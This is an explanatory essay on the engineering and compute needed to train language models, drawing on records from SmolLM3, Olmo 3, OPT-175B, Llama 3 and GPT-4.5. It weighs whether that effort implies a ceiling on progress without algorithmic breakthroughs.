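# Engineering effort in building neural networks, and whether it implies a ceiling on progress without algorithmic breakthroughs

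## What building a neural network involves

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by fitting the network to examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, can have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and building a good one takes a lot of skilled work and computing power. Does that effort show that existing methods are near a ceiling, beyond which more engineering and computing power cannot in practice raise capability without an algorithmic breakthrough (a new method that turns computing power into capability more effectively)? Or can steady growth in computing power and many small improvements keep raising capability?

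### What training does

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and most general stage, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter, and zero for a probability of one. Builders watch the average loss over a lot of text, and a lower average is better.

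Training repeats one cycle, usually hundreds of thousands or millions of times. The chips run a batch of text through the network and compute the loss. They then work backwards through the network to calculate how changing each parameter would affect the loss. The optimizer, a rule for updating the parameters based on these calculations, shifts each one slightly, and the learning rate controls the size of the shift. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training. The architecture, optimizer, hyperparameters and schedule together make up the training recipe.

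### From raw text to a training recipe

Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and datasets, followed the usual order of work when it built SmolLM3, a small language model meant to run on phones. The team had roughly three months, and *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), published by the company, records what they decided, tested and had to repair.

The team mostly reused datasets that earlier projects had already cleaned, so the first steps of preparing raw data are easier to see in Olmo 3, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software removed spam, pages of unsuitable length and non-English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies reduced this to 9.7 billion, and a small classifier then scored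 the quality of each remaining document. Computers did all of this sorting, but people wrote the rules, picked the examples of good and bad text used to train the classifier, and decided which kinds of text to favour.

Developers also have to decide how much of each kind of data the model should see. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters each on different mixtures. They then fitted a formula that predicted test results from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. Hugging Face tuned its mixture by hand, and settled on 75% English web text, 12% text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics for the first and longest stage of training.

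The next part is the architecture, meaning which calculations the network performs and in what order. Researchers who measure progress in language modelling often compare two architectures.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is a recurrent network. It processes text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its memory, from each token to the next. Small trained components called gates control the memory. In the standard form, the new memory equals the old memory times a "forget" gate, plus new information times an "input" gate, and a third gate controls how much of the result reaches the rest of the network. Each token takes the same amount of work however long the text is. But everything the network retains from earlier text has to fit into that memory, and the calculation for token 500 can't begin until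 the one for token 499 has finished, so the network makes poor use of chips designed to do thousands of calculations at once.

The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no running memory of this sort. It uses attention, an operation in which the calculation for each token draws directly on all the earlier ones. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. During training, the chips can do this for every token of a passage at once because the whole passage is already available. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

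SmolLM3 is a Transformer. Its builders started from the designs of earlier models and ruled out two newer variants. They rejected a mixture of experts because all its parameters must fit in a phone's memory, even though it uses only some of them for each token. They also had too little time to explore a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers.

The team chose a size of 3 billion parameters and let the available hardware set the length of training: 384 Nvidia H100 chips for about a month, enough for 11 trillion tokens. These two numbers give the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the usual approximation is:

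training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For SmolLM3, the rule gives 6 × 3 billion parameters × 11 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. This estimate omits the part of attention's computation that depends on passage length, and it covers only the final training run.

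Builders do trial runs before the final run because they cannot work out from theory alone which changes will help. A typical trial for SmolLM3 trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion, which took a little under one hundredth of the final run's compute. The team used a smaller setup for most of the demonstrations in its playbook, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, which takes eight chips about a day and a half. The team ran more than 100 trials while developing SmolLM3 and tried to change only one thing at a time so that it could tell what had caused any difference. An ablation is a trial that removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributes, though many builders, including Hugging Face, use the word for any such small test.

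Hugging Face's post *SmolLM3* describes a successful test of grouped-query attention, in which several parallel attention calculations share the same keys and values. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, it performed as well as the older design and needed much less memory.

The Hugging Face team also scored each trial on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about science, common sense and other subjects, because a lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. For example, the team points out that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the next token is easier to predict.

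Tuning the hyperparameters works in much the same way. In one demonstration, the team trained its 1-billion-parameter model with four learning rates. At 0.05 the loss shot up almost at once and never recovered; at 0.0001 it fell steadily but slowly; 0.0005 and 0.005 both did well. For SmolLM3 itself, the team narrowed the choice to 0.0002 and 0.0003. The higher rate did slightly better in short runs, but the team chose the lower one because a long run at the higher rate was more likely to become unstable. A sweep like this can run unattended, but someone has to decide how much risk of instability to accept for a small gain.

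The team also tried three optimizers and kept AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients (the directions of change computed in the training cycle). In the trials, AdamW was the most stable but reached a somewhat higher loss than the tuned alternatives. Trying every combination of such settings would take far too much computation, so builders start with values that worked for a similar model and search nearby. Some also use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small runs, to predict good settings for a large one.

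### The large run, post-training and testing

In principle, the large run needs little from people once it starts, because the chips repeat the training cycle for a month, but SmolLM3's processing speed collapsed within hours of the launch. The shared storage system was running out of room for the 24 terabytes of training data and kept moving parts of it elsewhere, so the chips had to wait. The engineers copied the data onto each machine, but sharp drops in speed continued. They traced these to the program that feeds data to the chips. It built an index that grew with the planned number of steps, and the trial runs had been too short to reveal the fault. A replacement program ended the drops but made the loss noisier because it fed long documents in one piece, so the team reshuffled the data.

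The second launch ran smoothly for two days. Then, at about 1 trillion tokens, benchmark scores showed SmolLM3 doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same point, although the loss curve looked healthy. The engineers had already tested almost everything else in the setup, so there were few possible causes. The software that split the model across two chips had used the same random seed for both parts, so their starting values were correlated. The engineers found and fixed the bug within a day and restarted the run.

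From then on, the team mostly monitored the run, though it also changed the data. The first 8 trillion tokens came from the general mixture. The team added higher-quality code and mathematics for the next 2 trillion, and worked reasoning examples for the last 1.1 trillion, while the learning rate fell. It then trained the model in short additional stages on passages of up to 64,000 tokens, instead of 4,000.

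After pre-training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training makes it more reliable at this, often beginning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests with good responses. Preference tuning follows, using pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

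Post-training runs are much shorter than pre-training runs, but builders repeat them more often. To fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, using 256 chips for each, and then spent about 12 hours evaluating the results, merging models and confirming which version to keep. They attribute the repetition to theory being less developed for post-training, especially for reinforcement learning.

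Builders test a model throughout the process. The tests for the post-trained SmolLM3 included 198 graduate-level science questions and 30 competition mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each mathematics problem to average out chance. Builders also search the training data for text that overlaps with the test questions, since a model that has already seen the answers will score too well. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks while developing their base model and ran them only for the release. Benchmarks miss some faults. Hugging Face discovered a bug in its data processing by chatting with unfinished versions of SmolLM3. The bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) from the post-training data.

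### Where improvement comes from and how to measure it

A new model can improve on the last one for several reasons. The simplest is more compute, used to train a larger model, train on more tokens, or both. Training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute. Improvements can also come from better algorithms, which include architectures, optimizers and training methods. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is an example. Better data can help too, through stricter filtering, a better mixture, or text that other models have written for the purpose.

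The fourth is systems work, the engineering that keeps the chips busy. A chip never reaches its theoretical peak because it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. In the pre-training of the larger Olmo 3 model, each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second, which by the same rule comes to about 380 trillion FLOP per second. Ettinger and colleagues put the utilisation, the share of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic, at roughly 41%. Hugging Face planned SmolLM3 around about 30%. Going from 30% to 40% would give a team a third more training compute from the same chips in the same month, but would not change what a model gains from each FLOP. That gain depends on algorithms and data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, groups improvements in both as software progress, meaning a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability.

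Researchers usually measure such progress by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the old method needs to match the new one. If an old recipe needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new recipe needs 5 × 10²¹, the gain is 2. Epoch AI calls the gain multiplied by the compute used "effective compute". A team that uses 10²² FLOP on the new recipe gets the result that would have needed 2 × 10²² with the old one. The losses are comparable only if both are measured on the same test text, split into tokens the same way. Researchers can match the methods on a benchmark score instead of the loss.

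A gain measured at one level of compute may not hold at another. If the old recipe needs twice the compute of the new one to reach the same capability, both in a small run and in a run a thousand times larger, the improvement is scale-invariant. On a graph of capability against compute (with compute on a logarithmic scale), it moves the whole curve left by the same distance. If the old recipe needs twice the compute in the small run but eight times as much in the large one, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a trial on a small model would understate its value at full size. Other changes lose their advantage as compute grows, so a small trial would overstate their value.

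## The argument for a ceiling and the main positions

The inference from effort to a ceiling is easier to judge with its steps written out:

1. Good neural networks take a great deal of skilled labour and computing power to build.
2. Each further unit of labour or computing power buys a smaller gain than the one before.
3. Shrinking gains add up to a limited total, so existing methods are approaching a level of capability that they cannot pass.
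4. Only an algorithmic breakthrough can raise that level.

If all four premises hold, progress without a breakthrough will level off however hard people work. A breakthrough here means a change of method that makes the loss fall faster as training compute grows, or that opens a new way of using compute, so finding a better learning rate doesn't count.

A version of this worry predates large language models. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) described recent progress as closer to tinkering than to science. It raised the possibility that researchers had already got most of what they could out of backpropagation, the backward calculation in each training cycle. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the procedure in the 1980s, complained in the article that researchers at most conferences presented minor variations instead of asking what current methods did badly.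 Progress did not plateau afterwards, and later language models still train by backpropagation, so researchers had far more to gain from it than the article suggested. But the Transformer was also introduced in 2017, and nobody knows how far tinkering would have got without it.

Premise 1 is not in serious doubt, but the later steps are weaker. A large total effort doesn't show how much the next unit of effort will achieve, so premise 2 needs its own evidence. Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2 either, because gains can keep shrinking without their total having a strict limit. If successive years of work add gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never passes 2. If they add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though it takes 4 years to pass 2, 31 to pass 4 and 1,674 to pass 8. Someone with a ten-year budget might not care about the difference,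 which is one reason people who argue about ceilings misunderstand each other.

### Three things people mean by a ceiling

People who say that AI is about to hit a wall may mean a hard limit, diminishing returns, or a slowdown once spending stops growing. A scaling law helps to separate them. A common form is:

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

Here C is the training compute, A is a constant fitted to the results, and E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The scaling exponent α determines how fast the loss falls towards E.

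A hard limit is a level that no amount of compute can pass, which is E in the formula. Some of this floor comes from the text itself, since no reader could predict every next word of a novel. A floor on loss is therefore not necessarily a ceiling on what a model can do. Running out of something other than compute, such as new training text, could also impose a hard limit.

Diminishing returns are milder than a ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that the scaling exponent α is 0.1. Multiplying the compute by ten then shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about 21%, so three tenfold increases would take it from 1.00 to 0.79, 0.63 and 0.50. Each increase costs about ten times as much as the last and reduces the loss by less, but the same formula holds throughout, and the next increase will still help. Whether that increase is worth paying for depends on how much capability comes with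 a small drop in loss, which the formula doesn't measure.

Progress can slow without any change in what the methods can do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year. If a developer also triples its spending every year, its compute grows by a factor of 3.9 a year, and a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If spending then levels off, compute grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year, and the next tenfold increase takes almost nine years. A plot of the developer's results against time would show progress nearly stopping, although the results would still lie on the same curve when plotted against compute.

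Premise 2, if true, establishes only diminishing returns, while the conclusion of the argument is a hard limit.

### Other explanations of the effort

Building a model may be expensive without implying a ceiling, because much of the cost goes into things that builders can reuse. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that OpenAI built GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on a 2018 architecture, mostly because the software for it already worked. Hugging Face similarly took most of SmolLM3's data from earlier projects. If builders make the tools for the first model of a kind, they get more from the same labour on the next one, and premise 2 fails. The cost of reaching a fixed result certainly falls. Byrnes discusses nanochat, a small project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. But a tool that works at one scale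 can fail at the next, as the SmolLM3 team found when its data loader slowed down during the long training run.

Engineers also have to work hard just to maintain utilisation as they add chips. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical peak performance. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40% until some clever engineering brings it back to 60%. An outsider sees the same utilisation on a bigger computer and credits the whole improvement to compute, although the new machine would have done a third less useful work without the engineering. Premise 2 can therefore look true simply because people credit compute with gains that also depended on engineering.

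Engineering to use hardware more efficiently has a hard limit, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Ettinger and colleagues reached 41% with Olmo 3, so perfect engineering would yield at most another factor of 2.4. Byrnes guesses that optimisation on fixed hardware might make a careless first implementation 20 times as efficient, and still give another factor of 3 many months later, but he doesn't believe the gains can keep multiplying year after year. This limits one source of improvement but does not restrict growth in compute, data or algorithms.

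Heavy spending may also be a sign that returns are high, which would contradict premise 2. A company that expects little from another round of work has a reason to stop. Companies pay billions of dollars a year for expert-written training data, which Byrnes takes as evidence that better data improves their best models. Gwern estimates that training GPT-3 cost around $5 million in 2020, roughly the annual cost of a small team of machine-learning researchers, which looks cheap for the resulting model. The spending isn't conclusive evidence of high returns, because companies may also spend out of fear of their rivals.

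Premise 4 has a different problem, because it treats engineering and breakthroughs as separate activities. *Brains and backprop* (2018), a blog post about forecasting AI, points out that the right algorithm with slightly wrong hyperparameters may not work at all, and that one test can take weeks to years of chip time. A researcher who tries a new idea and gets a bad result often can't tell whether the idea or the settings were at fault. Finding breakthroughs therefore takes a lot of routine tuning, which would continue even in a field with many breakthroughs.

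Anyone defending premise 3 has to explain why existing methods in particular would stop producing progress. One possible reason is how networks learn. Gradient descent, the family of training procedures that includes AdamW, follows only the local slope of the loss, and people compensate with schedules, sweeps and restarts. If this work gets harder faster than networks grow, more effort will eventually stop producing gains. However, in a network with very many parameters, most points where the slope is zero still seem to have a downward direction, so getting stuck may be less of a problem than a picture of hills and valleys suggests. Heavy tuning shows that the search is inefficient, but it doesn't show that the search can't find further improvements.

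### A conceptual problem or an engineering problem?

The ceiling argument rests on an older question about whether researchers still lack some essential idea for human-level AI, or have the right ideas and need to improve them a great deal. *Brains and backprop* calls this the "secret sauce question" and proposes looking for the answer in neuroscience.

The brain uses about as much power as a laptop and learns from far fewer examples than it has connections. If it does this without backpropagation, evolution must have found a better algorithm, and AI researchers have a conceptual gap to close. If the brain does use backpropagation, researchers have arrived at the same solution as evolution, and the remaining work is mostly engineering. But evolution may have been unable to build backpropagation out of neurons, much as it never gave animals wheels. In that case, the absence of backpropagation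 from the brain would be weak evidence about whether it is the best method.

Readers raised two good objections in the discussion under the post. First, backpropagation is only one way of calculating gradients, so the brain could learn by gradient descent without it. Second, two systems with the same learning rule may represent the world very differently, so a brain that used backpropagation could still depend on ideas that AI lacks. Finding out whether the brain uses backpropagation would therefore narrow the question but not settle it.

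A commenter, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, offered a thought experiment that bears more directly on effort. In it, 20 good graduate students from 1990 get the computers, software tools and data of 2017, but none of the AI research done in between. He thought it plausible that they would come close to the best results of 2017 within three years, or 60 person-years of work. He thought success more likely than not if they could also ask for one bit of advice a month, such as whether to explore a certain approach. They would get at most 36 yes-or-no answers, which he considered far too little advice to replace a deep theoretical insight. The students would miss many tricks and probably set no records. If he was right, the field had needed few big ideas since 1990, and the main doubt was whether there were too many small things to work out. Nobody can run the experiment, and he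 was judging the AI of 2017, before large language models.

### Scaling general methods

Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from seventy years of AI history that general methods eventually outperform others because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but progress then flattens and an approach that uses much more computation overtakes theirs. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, Go programs that combined search with learning from self-play overtook those built on human knowledge. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal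 tract.

Sutton therefore does predict a ceiling, but only for efforts to build in human knowledge. He thinks that search and learning can keep improving with compute almost without limit. Model building today involves both kinds of work. A person who writes rules for filtering web pages is putting in human judgement, whereas a program that trains hundreds of small models to find the best data mixture is searching. The winning approaches in his examples used new methods as well as more compute. His history is therefore a good reason to bet on whatever method makes the best use of more compute, but a weaker reason to expect that method to be the one used today.

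Gwern makes the stronger claim that simple networks and learning algorithms, applied to varied data at sufficient scale, are enough for general intelligence. His main evidence was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using a design he considered obsolete. He had expected the gains to start tailing off by about 100 billion parameters, but they continued along the predicted curve. GPT-3 could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so.

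He also suggests a mechanism, in which a large network contains a vast number of possible partial solutions and the easiest to find are superficial ones, such as memorising sums. Memorising works well with a small amount of data, because a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take. With text from across the Internet, there are too many sums to memorise, and the general procedure becomes the more efficient way to reduce the loss. More scale would therefore push networks from memorising towards something closer to understanding, without anyone adding a component for it. Gwern admits that researchers still debate why this happens.

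He argues that premise 3 is wrong because the gains continue well beyond the scales reached so far. This is an extrapolation, and he acknowledges that a smooth loss curve doesn't show which abilities will appear or when. He also lists many flaws in GPT-3 that better algorithms could fix, so he isn't claiming that research is pointless.

### New ideas

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who helped start the scaling era, said in late 2025 that it was ending. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when pre-training was a low-risk investment for companies because adding data and compute reliably improved the model. But the supply of text is finite, and computers are already very large. He said another hundredfold increase in scale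 would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

More fundamentally, Sutskever argues that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. A model can pass hard tests yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

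Sutskever considers the reply that evolution gave people a head start. He thinks it probably did for vision and movement, which complicates a comparison he credits to Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, who pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. But evolution can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, and people learn those efficiently too. Sutskever infers that the brain uses some better learning principle that AI researchers could also find. He has views on what it is but declined to share them, and he allows that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the job harder.

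It also isn't quite an argument for a ceiling. Sutskever expects AI developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether things are going well, but he says they would only let a model learn faster what it could learn anyway. By the definition above, that is an efficiency gain, not a breakthrough. A few days after the interview, he clarified that scaling will keep producing improvements and won't stall, but that something important will still be missing, as The Decoder reported in *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). In effect, he rejects premise 3 for most measures of capability but accepts something like it for the ability to learn as people do.

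Sutskever does not think that finding new ideas requires the largest computers. The Transformer's inventors used no more than 64 chips from 2017 for any one experiment. Patel objected that the Transformer won people over only as researchers tested it at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Confirming an idea may therefore take much more compute than first trying it. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, a research company with less money than its largest rivals, so he has an interest in ideas mattering more than compute, while those rivals have the opposite interest.

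Others who think something is missing disagree about what it is. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves instead of predicting text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and concepts. Their agreement that AI needs a new idea therefore supports any particular idea less than it might seem to.

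### Many small discoveries

Some people expect progress to come from many separate improvements, rather than mostly from scale alone or one great idea. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a steady supply of "compute multipliers", changes that let a company get the same result with less compute. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei says that leading companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes ones of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. In 2025 he guessed that together they amounted to a multiplier of about 4 a year.

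Small gains can produce a large total gain if they multiply. Eight gains of 1.2 times each, for example, give a factor of about 4.3. They multiply fully only if each still works at full scale and removes a different inefficiency, since two fixes for the same problem help little more than one. If people keep finding separate gains, premise 1 is true but gives no reason to expect a ceiling, because the labour is producing the progress. Premise 3 would be false, because the supply of improvements would not have run low.

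Byrnes presents this as one side of a debate that began before language models. Some people expect thousands of person-years of discoveries that together improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. Others expect people to get very quickly to near the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. He loosely associates this second view with Christiano, and 60 person-years of work by graduate students fits it well.

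He thinks the history of language models favours early arrival. Leaving aside the Transformer and well-chosen hyperparameters, he puts the gains from core algorithms since 2018 at less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. This combines a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and perhaps 2 for everything else. The estimate excludes longer passages of text, better data and post-training methods, which he considers important. It is best treated as a rough guess, because he wrote the post quickly, calls himself far from an expert on the topic, and raised the estimate from 3–5 to 10 after readers pushed back.

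If Byrnes is right, efficiency peaks early, meaning that builders soon get as much capability as they can from a given amount of compute and data. More compute or data would still help, so the view doesn't imply a ceiling on capability. It would also make a breakthrough matter more. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models one day, and thinks that its developers would get near its best efficiency so fast that capabilities could rise very suddenly.

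### What researchers believe

Most researchers surveyed doubt that scale alone will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025) and received 475 responses. Academia was the main affiliation of 67%, and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% answered that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only the language models named in the headline.

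The 76% may rest on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. A similar share for AGI would mean between 150 and 260 answers, from people interested enough in the subject to pick it. Many respondents also held a view much closer to Marcus's than to Gwern's. On the reasoning questions, AAAI found that 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires.

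A survey like this is good evidence that doubt is widespread, especially among academics, but poor evidence of a ceiling. Someone who expects current approaches to hit a hard limit would answer "unlikely", but so might someone who expects scale to succeed when combined with a decade of small discoveries. Expert opinion has also been wrong before. Gwern recalls that most observers, himself included, expected GPT-3's size to bring diminishing or even negative returns. AAAI published the results in March 2025, so respondents hadn't seen any models released since.

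### What each position predicts

The positions overlap, because a person could expect scale to take language models a long way and a new method to take AI further. But they lead to different expectations about the evidence, and the first row gives the expectations that follow from the ceiling argument.

| Position | Scaling curves | Ablations | Record of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods are near a hard limit | Loss stops falling as earlier runs predicted | New changes to the recipe gain less and less | Results level off while compute is still growing |
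| Scaling general methods is enough | The same curve continues through many more tenfold increases | Most refinements matter little, and less at larger compute | Capability rises with compute, without special methods for each task |
| New ideas are needed | Loss keeps falling | A few changes of method account for most of the gain | Test scores rise, but learning from few examples and reliability on unfamiliar work lag behind |
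| Many small discoveries add up | The curve moves to lower compute year after year | Many components each give a modest gain, and the gains multiply | Steady improvement, even at fixed compute |
| Efficiency peaks early | The curve moves quickly after a new method appears, then hardly at all | After the main change of method, the rest add little | Gains come from compute and data until the next change of method |

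## Records of the labour and compute that model building takes

Builders' own records are the best evidence for the first premise of the ceiling argument, that good networks take a lot of labour and computing power. They are also relevant to the second premise, because they help distinguish work that builders must repeat for every larger model from work that only has to succeed once.

### Keeping a long run going

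In 2022 Meta published an unusually full record of training OPT-175B, a language model the same size as GPT-3. The run began in November 2021 and took about two months on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) attributes at least 35 manual restarts to hardware failures. Each time, engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. They removed more than 100 machines in total, and the paper estimates from this that software restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times.

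The loss also diverged at times, climbing when it should have been falling. The engineers then restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. They chose checkpoints after which the numbers in the network's final layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. They once replaced AdamW with a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they switched back. Most builders would rather settle such choices in advance with a sweep. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of notes that uses OPT-175B as a case study, reports that the team had no time for much tuning at that size. The team had already abandoned one full-scale attempt, run 11, and started a new line with run 12.

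All this took up a lot of machine time. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, divides the run's total arithmetic by the speed of the chips and gets about 33 days of computing. Sources differ on whether the run lasted 56 or 63 days, so he puts the uptime at between 52% and 59%. The true figure may be higher, because he used the top speed that Zhang and colleagues reported and so counted any slower running as downtime.

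The team was small for a project of this size. The paper has 19 authors, and a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes the 114-page logbook as months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

In 2024 Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 H100 chips. Over 54 days the training run had 419 failures, and automatic systems handled 99% of the recoveries. The run had one failure per 2,060 days of chip time, compared with one restart per 570 or so for OPT-175B, though the two counts may define failure differently. Even so, the number of failures that needed an engineer seems to have dropped from at least 35 with OPT-175B to about four with Llama 3, on a cluster 16 times as large. Meta can reuse the recovery software its engineers had to write, so this kind of labour need not grow in proportion to the number of chips.

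Divergence may also be getting easier to prevent. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported no sudden jumps in the loss while it trained Kimi K2 (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. It had added a step to its optimizer that keeps attention scores from growing too large.

Teams without this experience still have to acquire it. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) is a lecture for people who know supercomputers but may be new to language models. It uses lessons from the laboratory's own runs to cover failures, shared file systems, checkpoints and automatic restarts. The SmolLM3 team's first launch failed in 2025 because of a shared storage system, although other builders had been training much larger models for years.

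### OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5

The most revealing account from a leading company is a recorded conversation among OpenAI staff about GPT-4.5, a very large model that the company released in 2025 to a mixed reception. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* transcribes parts of it, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a machine-made summary with further quotations. The team started about two years before the conversation, when it knew that a big new cluster was coming, and prepared for roughly a year before training began. It did several very large trial runs, which OpenAI calls de-risking runs, and checked that the benefit of each new feature would persist at larger scale. In the six to nine months before the launch, the model's designers worked closely with the designers of the computer systems.

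OpenAI's team had to spread training over several clusters and change how the system kept track of its state, because no single cluster had enough computing power to simply run the GPT-4 software on more chips, according to Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect. The team launched the run with many issues unresolved, because fixing everything first would have delayed it too long. Hardware failed often at first, as a new generation of chips tends to, and less often later. During the run, the estimated time to completion on the team's status tracker fell from about two years to something "tangible".

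One bug illustrates the work. The run was crashing about once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough to ignore, but the engineers kept looking and voted on the likely cause of several problems. The correct answer, which got the fewest votes, was a fault in a simple summation routine in PyTorch, a widely used public software library. The fault was in a code path that few other programs used. Correcting it fixed several problems that had looked unrelated. Extra compute would not have found this bug, but the fix was small once someone had found it.

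Deciphr AI quotes a speaker as saying that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, though its summary is machine-made and may name the wrong model. Rebuilding an older model takes far fewer people. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports that Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training, guessed that five to ten people could now rebuild GPT-4. He had some evidence, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, which is about as good as GPT-4, with a much smaller team using methods from the GPT-4.5 project. His colleague Daniel Selsam added that just knowing that someone else has done something makes it "immensely easier".

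The five to ten people would have OpenAI's software, data and trained staff behind them, so the guess leaves out a lot of earlier labour. But it suggests that much of the effort in a leading model goes into doing something for the first time, which helps explain how teams can be large while costs fall. The guess doesn't show how hard the next step will be. Tootoonchian thought the system used for GPT-4.5 was already at the limit of what his team could keep up with, and for another tenfold increase he wanted a system that could tolerate faults with less human supervision.

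One speaker in the conversation also made a version of the ceiling argument, calling the Transformer spectacular at using data but saying "there's a ceiling to how deep of an insight it can gain". For parts of GPT-4.5, data had replaced compute as the scarce input. The team proposed a series of modest improvements in data efficiency, "10% here, 20% there", and a speaker said it would be foolish to predict walls without a reason. The speakers have a stake in the answer, but their opinions are more specific than most. If they are right, growth in compute alone would run into a shortage of data, which the usual kind of engineering might still ease.

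### Where the money goes

Staff account for a large part of the cost of developing a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, breaks down the cost of several leading models, including experiments as well as the final training run. Counting company shares as pay, research staff made up 29–49% of the total and hardware 47–64%. Without the shares, staff fell to 19–33% and hardware rose to 61–76%. Energy never exceeded 7%. The hardware figures are amortised, so they include only the part of the chips' value that each project used up.

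Most of the compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data generation and other development work. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, experiments used most of OpenAI's total compute in 2024, even counting the compute used to serve customers.

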